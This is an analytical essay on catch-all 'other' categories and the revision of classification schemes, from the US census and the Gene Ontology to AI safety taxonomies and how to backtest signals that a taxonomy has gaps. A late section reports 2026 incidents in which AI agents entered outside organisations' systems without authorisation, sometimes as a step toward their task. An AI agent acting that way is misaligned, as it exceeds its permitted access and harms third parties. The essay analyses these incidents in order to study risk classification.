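In 1910, American census takers wrote "Ot" beside anyone who fitted none of the listed races. KQED's *The 'Some other race' group was not supposed to be this big* reports that this group included 5,012 Koreans, 3,249 Filipinos and 2,545 "Hindus". By 2000, people filled in the form themselves and could tick a box for "Some other race".

Many of those who ticked "Some other race" were Latino. The form asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, and the race question had no Latino option. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. updates how it classifies people by race, ethnicity* quotes a civil rights group's figure that nearly 44% of Latinos chose "Some other race" or skipped the question.

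According to KCLU (2021), "Some other race" was the third-largest racial group in 2000 and 2010 and the second-largest in 2020. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) reports 49.9 million people in the category, up 129% since 2010, compared with 46.9 million in the Black population. Both figures include people who chose more than one race. USAFacts' *What does the Census mean by "Some Other Race"?* (2024) reports that the category covered 15.1% of the country and that nearly 28 million people chose it alone.

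Some of this growth came from a change to the 2020 form, which added spaces where people who ticked White or Black could write in their origins. The Census Bureau (2023) collected more than 350 million detailed answers about race and ethnicity, six times as many as in 2010. The bureau classifies an answer such as "Mexican" to the race question as "Some other race" (Census Bureau, *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census*, 2023), so someone who ticked White and wrote "Mexican" could count as both White and "Some other race".

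A rise of 129% implies that about 21.8 million people were in the category in 2010. Even if new coding produced every 2020 answer that combined "Some other race" with another race, the 28 million people who chose "Some other race" alone would exceed that total. So at least part of the growth is probably real, but the whole 129% can't be read as a change in how Americans see themselves.

### Sixteen years from research to a new standard

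The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the race and ethnicity categories for all federal agencies. It issued them in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024. The latest revision put race and ethnicity in one question, with "Hispanic or Latino" as an option beside White, Black and the others, and added "Middle Eastern or North African". Its history runs back at least to 2008:

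| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The Census Bureau starts to explore a combined question |
| 2014 | OMB sets up a working group on the categories |
| 2015 | The bureau tests new questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes |
| 2017 | OMB publishes the group's proposals, which the Trump administration later shelves |
| 2020 | "Some other race" becomes the second-largest group |
| 2022 | The Biden administration starts a new review |
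| 2024 | OMB adopts the combined question |

Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) gives the rise of "Some other race" as the main reason for the combined question. OMB's own notice, *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), gives broader reasons, such as migration and a growing number of people with more than one race. It also summarises public comments that a combined question would reduce "Some other race" answers. The timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) suggests that the catch-all's size mattered more than its sudden growth. The category was already the third-largest when research on the combined question began, 12 years before the 2020 census.

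*Next U.S. census will have new boxes* (Central Florida Public Media, 2024) reports that advocates had campaigned for the new Middle Eastern or North African category for more than three decades. The government had classified people from these groups as White, so much of the gap was inside a broad named category. Some of them chose "Some other race", but that count left out those who ticked White because it was the official answer.

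The years before 2024 are also the best example of a large catch-all that did not soon force a revision. "Some other race" was the third-largest group in two censuses in a row, yet the standards stayed the same. The bureau had proposed removing the option from the 2010 form, but since 2005 a law has required the census and the American Community Survey, the bureau's largest survey, to offer it. OMB's 1997 standards barred every other federal survey from offering it without such a law. Removing the option from the census would have hidden the clearest sign of the problem, and Latinos would still have had no suitable race to choose.

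Since then, politics has again influenced the classification more than the catch-all count has. In December 2025, the government's chief statistician revealed a new review of the 2024 standards, according to NPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025). In May 2026, the Census Bureau returned to the 1997 standards for the next American Community Survey, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports.

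Then, in September 2026, the bureau proposed dropping all questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. In the proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), it argues that the count should be "colorblind". The bureau also says a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, according to Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026). The plan would end the census count for "Some other race" before anyone had found a category for the people in it.

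### Predicting where the Gene Ontology would grow

The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for what gene products do. It grew from about 17,000 terms in January 2005 to 36,000 in January 2012. Biologists annotate gene products with its terms, and an annotation to a narrow term such as "mitochondrial fusion" also counts for the broader terms above it, such as "organelle fusion".

Pesquita and Couto (2012), in *Predicting the Extension of Biomedical Ontologies*, used 15 versions of an ontology, about six months apart, to predict which parts would gain new terms. They calculated 14 features for each term. Some describe the term's position in the ontology, such as how many narrower terms it has. Others count its annotations or the articles that mention it, or combine such counts. They backtested the method by training classifiers on earlier versions and checking the predictions against later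 ones.

Predicting exactly which terms would gain a new term directly below them worked badly, with an average F1 between 0.10 and 0.27. Predicting whether a whole area, meaning a term and everything below it, would grow worked much better. In the part of the ontology that covers biological processes, naive Bayes was the most cautious method. Of the areas it flagged, 87 to 90% grew (precision), but it flagged only 48 to 57% of the areas that grew (recall). Bayesian networks had lower precision, at 74 to 79%, but higher recall, at 78 to 79%.

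Flagging every area as likely to grow gives a baseline for these scores. At one level of the biological process hierarchy, an average of 29% of areas gained new terms, so flagging every area would have a precision of 0.29, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.45. The Bayesian networks scored 0.76 to 0.79. Among molecular functions, only 7.6% of areas grew, so the baseline F1 would be 0.14, while the best method scored 0.66. These baselines may be somewhat low, because the best methods predicted growth a year ahead and more areas grow in a longer period. Still, the predictions were clearly better than flagging every area.

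None of the 14 features is a catch-all count. The closest is the number of annotations made directly to a term, since a biologist may choose a broad term because no narrower one fits. A biologist may also choose a broad term because too little is known about the gene, which is closer to "unclear" than to "other". The number of direct annotations alone had an F1 of about 0.49, hardly better than flagging everything, compared with 0.73 for the total number of annotations in the area and 0.74 for the number of narrower terms.

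Larger areas have more places where a new term could appear, which explains part of this result. But Pesquita and Couto found that growth did not match what would happen if every term were equally likely to gain a new one. They suggest that the largest areas also attract the most interest. This fits with the ontology editors' efforts to update areas where they expect a lot of annotation soon. The features therefore seem to predict where experts will work, which may not be where the most important concepts are missing.

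The delay was much shorter than in psychiatry or the census. For example, the method predicted that the area for lipid transporter activity would grow by January 2010. It didn't, so this counted as an error. But one new term appeared there six months later and another a year later. The method predicts only additions like these. Pesquita and Couto say it can't predict the reorganisation of a whole branch, which is closer to what OMB did to race and ethnicity.

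Simple rules performed worse than the trained classifiers. In earlier work, Pesquita and Couto had flagged any term with more annotations or fewer narrower terms than its neighbours, and the predictions were very poor.

Researchers can also find missing concepts without counting misfits. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes NeXO, an ontology built by clustering data on how proteins interact. Many of its terms match terms in the Gene Ontology, and others are new concepts with independent experimental support.

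### The cost of a new list

A revision can break a time series because the same category name covers different items afterward. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Shows Increase in Multiracial Population in All Age Categories* (2023) warns readers to compare 2010 and 2020 with caution because the questions and coding had changed. OMB had not yet revised its categories, so changing how the bureau applied the old ones was enough to damage the comparison.

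The usual remedy is bridge coding, which means coding the same items under both versions. Statisticians who compile causes of death use it to calculate a comparability ratio for each category:

comparability ratio = items in the category under the new version ÷ items in it under the old version

*Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* describes a study of 2,825 women in which 2.2% had ever had anorexia under DSM-IV criteria and 3.6% under DSM-5 criteria, a ratio of about 1.6. Suppose another country found a rate of 2.2% in an old survey using DSM-IV and 4.0% in a new one using DSM-5. The change in criteria alone would raise 2.2% to about 3.6%, so about 0.4 points of the 1.8-point rise would need another explanation.

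A ratio from one population may be wrong for another. DSM-5 reduced the residual category in ordinary clinical samples, giving a ratio below 1, but the sample of people with obesity had a ratio of 21 ÷ 18, or about 1.2. Applying a clinic's ratio to that group would adjust the old figures in the wrong direction.

A ratio can also change over time. In the earlier forced-choice example, self-harm grew from 2,000 conversations to 2,200 because 200 cases of emotional dependence were counted as self-harm. If the company adds a category for emotional dependence and bridge-codes the later week, the ratio for self-harm is 2,000 ÷ 2,200, or 0.91. Applying that ratio to the earlier week would reduce a correct count of 2,000 to about 1,800. The company should therefore bridge-code samples from several periods.

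Bridge coding is possible only if the old records contain the information required to apply the new version. A researcher can apply DSM-5 to an old patient file that records weight and symptoms, but an old census form doesn't show which boxes a person would have ticked in a combined question, so the bureau has to ask people again. Its 2015 test included follow-up interviews with about 75,000 respondents to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify.

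Some revisions are much less disruptive than others. Between July 2011 and January 2012, the Gene Ontology gained 1,113 terms and lost 32. Adding a narrow term usually doesn't change the totals for the broader terms above it, because they include everything below them. Moving people of Middle Eastern descent out of the White category changes an existing total, and every agency that uses the categories has to change its forms and databases. OMB originally gave agencies five years to do so. A revision can also lose information. Some critics of the combined question fear that Afro-Latinos will tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and be left out of counts of Black Americans.

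### What "other" does to the people in it

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every classification makes some people and experiences visible and silences others. They return to catch-all categories in *Enacting Silence* (2007), an essay on people whom an information system cannot properly represent. On this view, institutions treat people classified as "other" differently, so the category is more than a statistical remainder.

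EDNOS shows how a common catch-all diagnosis can be neglected. When Fairburn and Bohn wrote, it was the most common eating disorder in outpatient clinics, yet the only treatment studies covered the small group with binge eating disorder. They had the impression that funders did not see residual diagnoses as a priority, and some countries restricted treatment or reimbursement for them. This neglect can delay a revision, because the evidence for a new category comes from studying the patients in the catch-all.

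Naming a category can also create risks. Bowker and Star write about apartheid South Africa, where the state used racial categories to decide where people could live and whom they could marry. The Census Bureau makes a related argument in draft documents described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, pointing out that the government used census data in the internment of Japanese Americans. Opponents reply that discrimination is harder to prove without data on race. Both arguments depend on what an institution will do with a category, which a catch-all count cannot measure.

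### Which lessons apply to AI taxonomies?

If a chatbot monitor puts many conversations in "other", some may be near misses, such as ordinary fraud that a strict definition excludes, while others may be a new kind of harm that nobody has named. Someone has to read them before choosing between a wider definition and a new category. These conversations are also likely to be neglected, as EDNOS was, because a company that tests its chatbot category by category will probably have no tests for them.

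The long delays apply less well to a taxonomy owned by one company, which can change it without waiting for a law or a new edition of a manual. If the company has kept the conversations, it can bridge-code thousands of them in a day. A shared standard such as AILuminate is more like the DSM, because many organisations have to agree on a change and want their old scores to remain comparable.

Another difference is who chooses the label. Americans who tick "Some other race" are telling the bureau that the list doesn't describe them. In an AI taxonomy, a model assigns the labels and may miss conversations that don't fit, and users usually know nothing about the list. A low "other" count is therefore weaker evidence that the categories fit in an AI taxonomy than in a census where people choose their own.

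The Gene Ontology result suggests caution in backtesting gap signals on AI taxonomies. If developers add categories mainly where they already do most of their research, category size could predict revisions well but be of little use for finding harms that nobody is studying.

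## Do gap signals predict revisions of AI taxonomies?

There is too little evidence to say whether gap signals predict revisions of AI taxonomies. The version histories needed to test this are short, and many revisions had causes that no count of misfits could have detected, such as a new product or a new expert report.

### A fair backtest

A fair backtest has five steps:

1. Freeze version one of the taxonomy and choose a cut-off date before anyone began drafting version two.
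2. Compute the signal from data that existed on that date, using a classifier that also existed then.
3. Flag the categories with the strongest signals, and fix the list before looking at version two.
4. List every change in version two.
5. Count the matches and compare them with what chance would produce.

Suppose the first version of a taxonomy has 100 categories and the revisers later change 10 of them. The gap signal flags 20 categories, including 7 of those 10. Its precision is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%, and its recall is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. Flagging 20 categories at random would catch 2 of the 10 changed categories on average, and would catch 7 or more about once in 2,500 tries.

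A simple rule is often harder to beat than chance. In the Gene Ontology, an area's size was already a good predictor of its growth. If flagging the 20 largest categories would have caught 6 of the 10, the gap signal added only one hit.

The analyst should also report the lead time. If the signal first crosses its threshold in March, and the revisers start drafting in September and publish in December, the lead time is nine months to publication and six to the start of drafting. The second figure is more useful because the revisers already knew about the problem by September. The backtest should also have a time limit, such as 12 months. Without one, a signal that always flags every category would eventually count as correct for every category that changes.

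New categories are harder to score because the signal can't flag a category that isn't on the old list. The analyst can instead flag clusters of items and later label those items under version two. A cluster might count as a hit if more than half of its items receive the same new category. The analyst has to set this rule in advance, since almost any cluster looks a little like some new category.

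Most AI taxonomies are too small for a single revision to give strong evidence that a gap signal predicts changes. If revisers change two hazards in a list of 12, a signal that flags three hazards, including both of those, has perfect recall, but flagging three at random would also catch both about once in 22 tries. If they change only one hazard, random flagging would catch it a quarter of the time. An analyst therefore has to pool several revisions, ideally choosing the signal's threshold on the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones.

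A good signal can also fail to predict revisions because the AI systems change. *MAADBench* ran the same tasks with teams of agents built on five different language models. Agents using GPT-5.4 chose the wrong next puzzle in 34% of cases, compared with 0% for DeepSeek-R1. But agents using DeepSeek-R1 failed to pick out a clue among distractions 54% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4. If a company switched between these models before revising its failure list, the old records would contain little evidence of the failures that the new version had to cover. A backtest should note such switches and score those revisions separately.

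### When the labelling model already knows the answer

Labeling the old data with a new model is the easiest way to spoil a backtest. The model's training data may include version two of the taxonomy, or accounts of the events that led to it. This label leakage makes the signal look stronger than it was at the time.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations from 2024 involve a harm that got its own category in 2025. The model that labelled them in 2024 put 40 of the 200 (20%) in "other". This raised the "other" rate from 3% to 3.4%, which is within the control limits of 2.5% and 3.5%. A 2026 model puts 140 (70%) there, which raises the rate to 4.4%, above the upper limit. A backtest that uses the 2026 model would therefore show a clear early warning that nobody could have seen in 2024.

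The newer model may be better at spotting misfits, whether or not it has read version two. Which of these advantages it has hardly matters for a backtest, because the analyst in 2024 had neither the newer model nor version two.

Leakage can enter at other steps too. If a new model names the clusters, it may describe some old conversations about trading bots as "collusion between agents", a phrase it learned from the later taxonomy. An embedding model trained on recent text may group those conversations more tightly than an older one would have. Human labelers can also introduce leakage if they have used version two before they label the old data.

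The best protection is to use the labels the company saved at the time. If it kept only the conversations, it can label them with an open model released before the revision. A quick check is to ask the model to list version two's categories from memory. A model that can recite them is unsuitable, although one that can't may still have learned the underlying concepts.

### How one risk taxonomy gained a category for groups of agents

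The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's frameworks and sorts them into domains and subdomains. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team started with an existing taxonomy of language-model risks that had six areas. One researcher tried to fit 100 risks into it. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of the AI system itself, security weaknesses, and competition between developers or poor governance. The team added a seventh area and several subcategories, then repeated the exercise with another 100 risks.

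Slattery and colleagues' rule was to change the taxonomy when risks didn't fit, so misfits predicted the changes only because the method required it. A backtest would mostly measure whether they followed their own rule. Some additions also didn't last. For example, one draft had a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons, but the final version groups them with cyberattacks and other means of mass harm.

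The public versions are a better test, because they have dates. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate numbers for what each one added:

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 67 risks each, compared with 18 each in the first version. One long framework on a new subject could therefore cause a jump in misfits by itself, and that jump would reflect the changed mix of frameworks as much as a gap in the taxonomy.

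The main change to the list of subdomains was the addition of multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and include conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one system to the next. The AI Incident Database uses an earlier edition with 23 subdomains. By spring 2025, when the repository covered 65 frameworks, the list had 24.

The most likely cause was a new report in which Cooperative AI Foundation staff and other researchers set out a taxonomy of multi-agent risks. The foundation's announcement, *New Report*, argues that these risks differ from those of single agents and names three main ways for groups of agents to fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Slattery and colleagues added this taxonomy after consulting experts. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) had already promised changes to risk definitions based on newly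 added frameworks.

An analyst working in August 2024 would probably have found few multi-agent risks to count. Even in the edition with 65 frameworks, only about three mention these risks, which make up 3% of the total. If most of that 3% came from the new report, the signal would have appeared at almost the same time as the revision.

Counting governance documents on each risk would not have predicted the new category for multi-agent risks either. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 AI governance documents covered each of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents. The exact ranking is uncertain because the collection consists mostly of American proposals and the model tended to report coverage that wasn't there.

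### Why other AI taxonomies changed

MLCommons had elections among its 13 hazard categories in version 0.5 but removed it from the 12 in AILuminate, although specialized advice still covers electoral advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who based their seven categories on AILuminate, left elections out because that part of the standard was still unstable. An "other" rate can't predict a removal like this, because a category can be removed even when every item fits the taxonomy.

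Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard had six categories in its first version (2023) and 14 in its third (2024). Thirteen of the 14 follow MLCommons's hazard categories, and the other covers abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run code. OpenAI's moderation tool went from seven categories in 2022 to 13 in 2024. It added categories for harassment and advice on illicit acts, and divided self-harm more finely.

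These changes and others from earlier in the story had quite different causes:

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| MIT adds multi-agent risks | A new report by experts |
| Llama Guard adds abuse of code interpreters | Models that can run code |
| Da Cruz Filho and colleagues leave that category out | Their product doesn't run code |
| They merge violence with weapons | Too little data on weapons, and similar signs in the text |
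| Anthropic starts to classify what Claude produces | Growth of its agent products |
| Li and colleagues add types of workflow failure | Repeated failures that fit no existing type |

Only the revision in the last row began with a count of misfits. In the second and third rows, two groups made opposite decisions about the same harm because their products differed. Each group's product plans would have predicted its decision better than any measurement of past conversations.

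This also means that a low backtest score can understate a signal's usefulness. An analyst should score the signal on all revisions first, then separately on those that the revisers say they made because items didn't fit. If the signal does well only on the second group, it can still be useful for finding gaps, even though it predicts the next version's contents poorly.

### Testing a frozen taxonomy on a later year

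Li and colleagues, whose 65 types of workflow failure cast doubt on much of MAST's coverage, also tested their own taxonomy with a temporal hold-out. They froze the taxonomy, then repeated their original literature search for July 2025 to 24 September 2026. Twelve new studies qualified, with 69 failures in total. The existing types covered 68 of them (98.6%).

The exception concerned "context collapse", which usually means that an agent loses important details as it keeps rewriting its own notes. Li and colleagues call it a candidate for a new type but have not added it. They added a type only when several GitHub records showed the same unlisted problem, and after each addition they rechecked the records they had already coded. This rule keeps out one-off problems, but it also delays the addition of real categories.

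Of the 69 failures, 68 fit one of the taxonomy's types, but by the Wilson formula, between 0.3% and 8% of later failures could fit none. This range is too narrow, because the failures came from only 12 studies and failures within a study tend to resemble one another. If a new kind of failure appeared in one study in ten, a sample of 12 studies would miss it 28% of the time.

Fitting is also an easy test to pass, because a record can go under one of the general types without anyone having understood it. Two people may agree that a failure belongs on the list but disagree about its type. In the original data, two annotators who chose types independently had a kappa of 0.72 for failures from papers and 0.65 for those from GitHub.

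The hold-out's greatest weakness is that all 12 studies are papers. In the original data, badly formatted input caused 65 of the 1,196 failures on GitHub and none of the 397 in papers. If later papers are like the earlier ones, a taxonomy with no type for badly formatted input would have passed this hold-out just as easily. Similarly, failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but 2.8% of those in papers. A second hold-out, from GitHub discussions after August 2025, would be much more informative about the problems that programmers report.

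The hold-out tests whether the list has lasted, not whether a signal predicts where it will change. But an analyst could turn it into a backtest fairly easily. If the next version adds context collapse, for example, the analyst could take the records from before mid-2025, cluster those under the general types, and check whether any cluster is about agents losing details from their notes. If one is, the signal came more than a year before the revision. If none is, the concept was either absent from the earlier records or scattered among the named types.

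### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI developers' own agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are a good test case, because they were serious and most safety taxonomies were written with other problems in mind. The taxonomies in use that January would have treated them very differently:

| Taxonomy | Closest category for a break-in by an agent |
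|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, 24 subdomains | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks |
| AI Incident Database, 23 subdomains | The same, without multi-agent risks |
| AILuminate | None for the agent's own actions |
| MAST | Ignoring the task's instructions |

AILuminate includes hacking under nonviolent crimes, but it tests what a chatbot writes. It would count a reply that explains how to break into a server as a violation, but it would not cover an agent that broke into one without explaining how. MAST covers the reasons a team of agents fails at its task. Its closest failure mode would group the break-in with saving a report in the wrong file format, and a team that completed its task by breaking in might not count as failing.

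The MIT repository had the opposite problem, with several categories that could apply. One subdomain covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and another covers dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber skills. A hurried labeller might also choose the subdomain for cyberattacks, though it is meant for people who misuse AI. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so two careful people could file the same break-in differently. An "other" rate would not show this gap, which is an unclear boundary between subdomains.

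The AI Incident Database's labels are another reason to doubt that a count would have helped. As of July 2026, software had automatically labelled 988 incidents using the MIT scheme. Of the 261 incidents about safety and failures of AI systems, 253 were under "lack of capability or robustness". At most eight were under the group's other subdomains, which include dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. If the software puts nearly every failure in one broad subdomain, it could put a break-in there too, and nobody would notice a few more incidents among 253.

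Under the scheme, 416 incidents are labelled as intentional, but only 281 as caused by a human and 8 as caused by "other". So at least 127 incidents are labelled as both intentional and caused by an AI, yet at most eight could be in the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals. The most likely explanation is labelling error, for example if the software labels the AI as the cause when a fraudster used it to clone a voice. Somebody would have to read the 127 incidents to be sure, and they would probably include any genuine cases of an agent acting against its developer's wishes.

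Intent is hard to judge in a break-in because the answer depends on whose goal the labeller considers. The scheme defines a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An agent may break into a server as a step towards finishing its task, which fits that definition, even though its developer did not expect it to.

The timing label can mislead in a similar way. Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed once end users, not just its developers, are using it. So if an agent breaks into another company's servers during a developer's internal test, the incident counts as pre-deployment even though it has real victims. Only 22 of the 988 incidents have that label. A sudden rise in that number could be a better sign of this kind of incident than any change in the subdomains, if the software applies the definition correctly.

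Some people did anticipate a related problem. In February, Campbell (2026) discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix*. He argued that groups of agents can behave in ways that no single model or prompt explains, and called this a distinct and underdeveloped category of risk. In a backtest, the score for this warning would depend on what counts as a hit. Campbell was right about the need to study groups of agents, but agents posting on a forum are very different from agents entering somebody else's servers. The warning was also an expert's reading of one event, so it is not evidence that a measured signal would have worked.

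A backtest might leave out these incidents. If an existing category roughly fits them, the owners may never revise the taxonomy, leaving no change for a signal to predict. Revisions are easy to count because they have dates, but they are an imperfect guide to which events mattered.

### Revising a sparse dictionary

Researchers have changed sparse dictionaries because of what the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, and the changes usually reduced the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs on medical text, and Delisle and Tan removed the largest direction before training.

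Lower error is weak evidence that anyone has added a missing concept. The clinical dictionaries are more convincing because some of their features had clear medical meanings. But O'Neill and colleagues trained these dictionaries from scratch rather than adding missing features to an existing list.

A backtest of dictionaries would compare a small dictionary with a larger one for the same layer of the same model. The small dictionary would serve as the first version of the taxonomy, and the revisions would be the features of the large dictionary that improve the small one's reconstruction when added to it. Leask and co-authors used this method to identify what a small dictionary lacked. The analyst would rank groups of text by the small dictionary's error, then check whether the new features fire mainly on the groups with the highest error.

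Total error may be a poor predictor of revisions. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens, so a high error often marks text that a larger dictionary will still reconstruct badly. The part of the error that a linear map can predict is more promising, because it shrank as dictionaries grew wider. Suppose the total error is 30 on legal text and 20 on Welsh text, and the linearly predictable part is 5 on legal text and 12 on Welsh. Ranking by total error puts legal text first, but a wider dictionary would probably gain more features for Welsh.

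The analyst should train several large dictionaries from different random starts and count a feature as new only if most of them contain a close match. Otherwise, some of the apparent changes will be accidents of one training run. With thousands of new features to predict, this test would have far more statistical power than one based on a list of 12 hazards. It would also avoid revisions driven by products or expert reports, because the same training procedure produces both versions.
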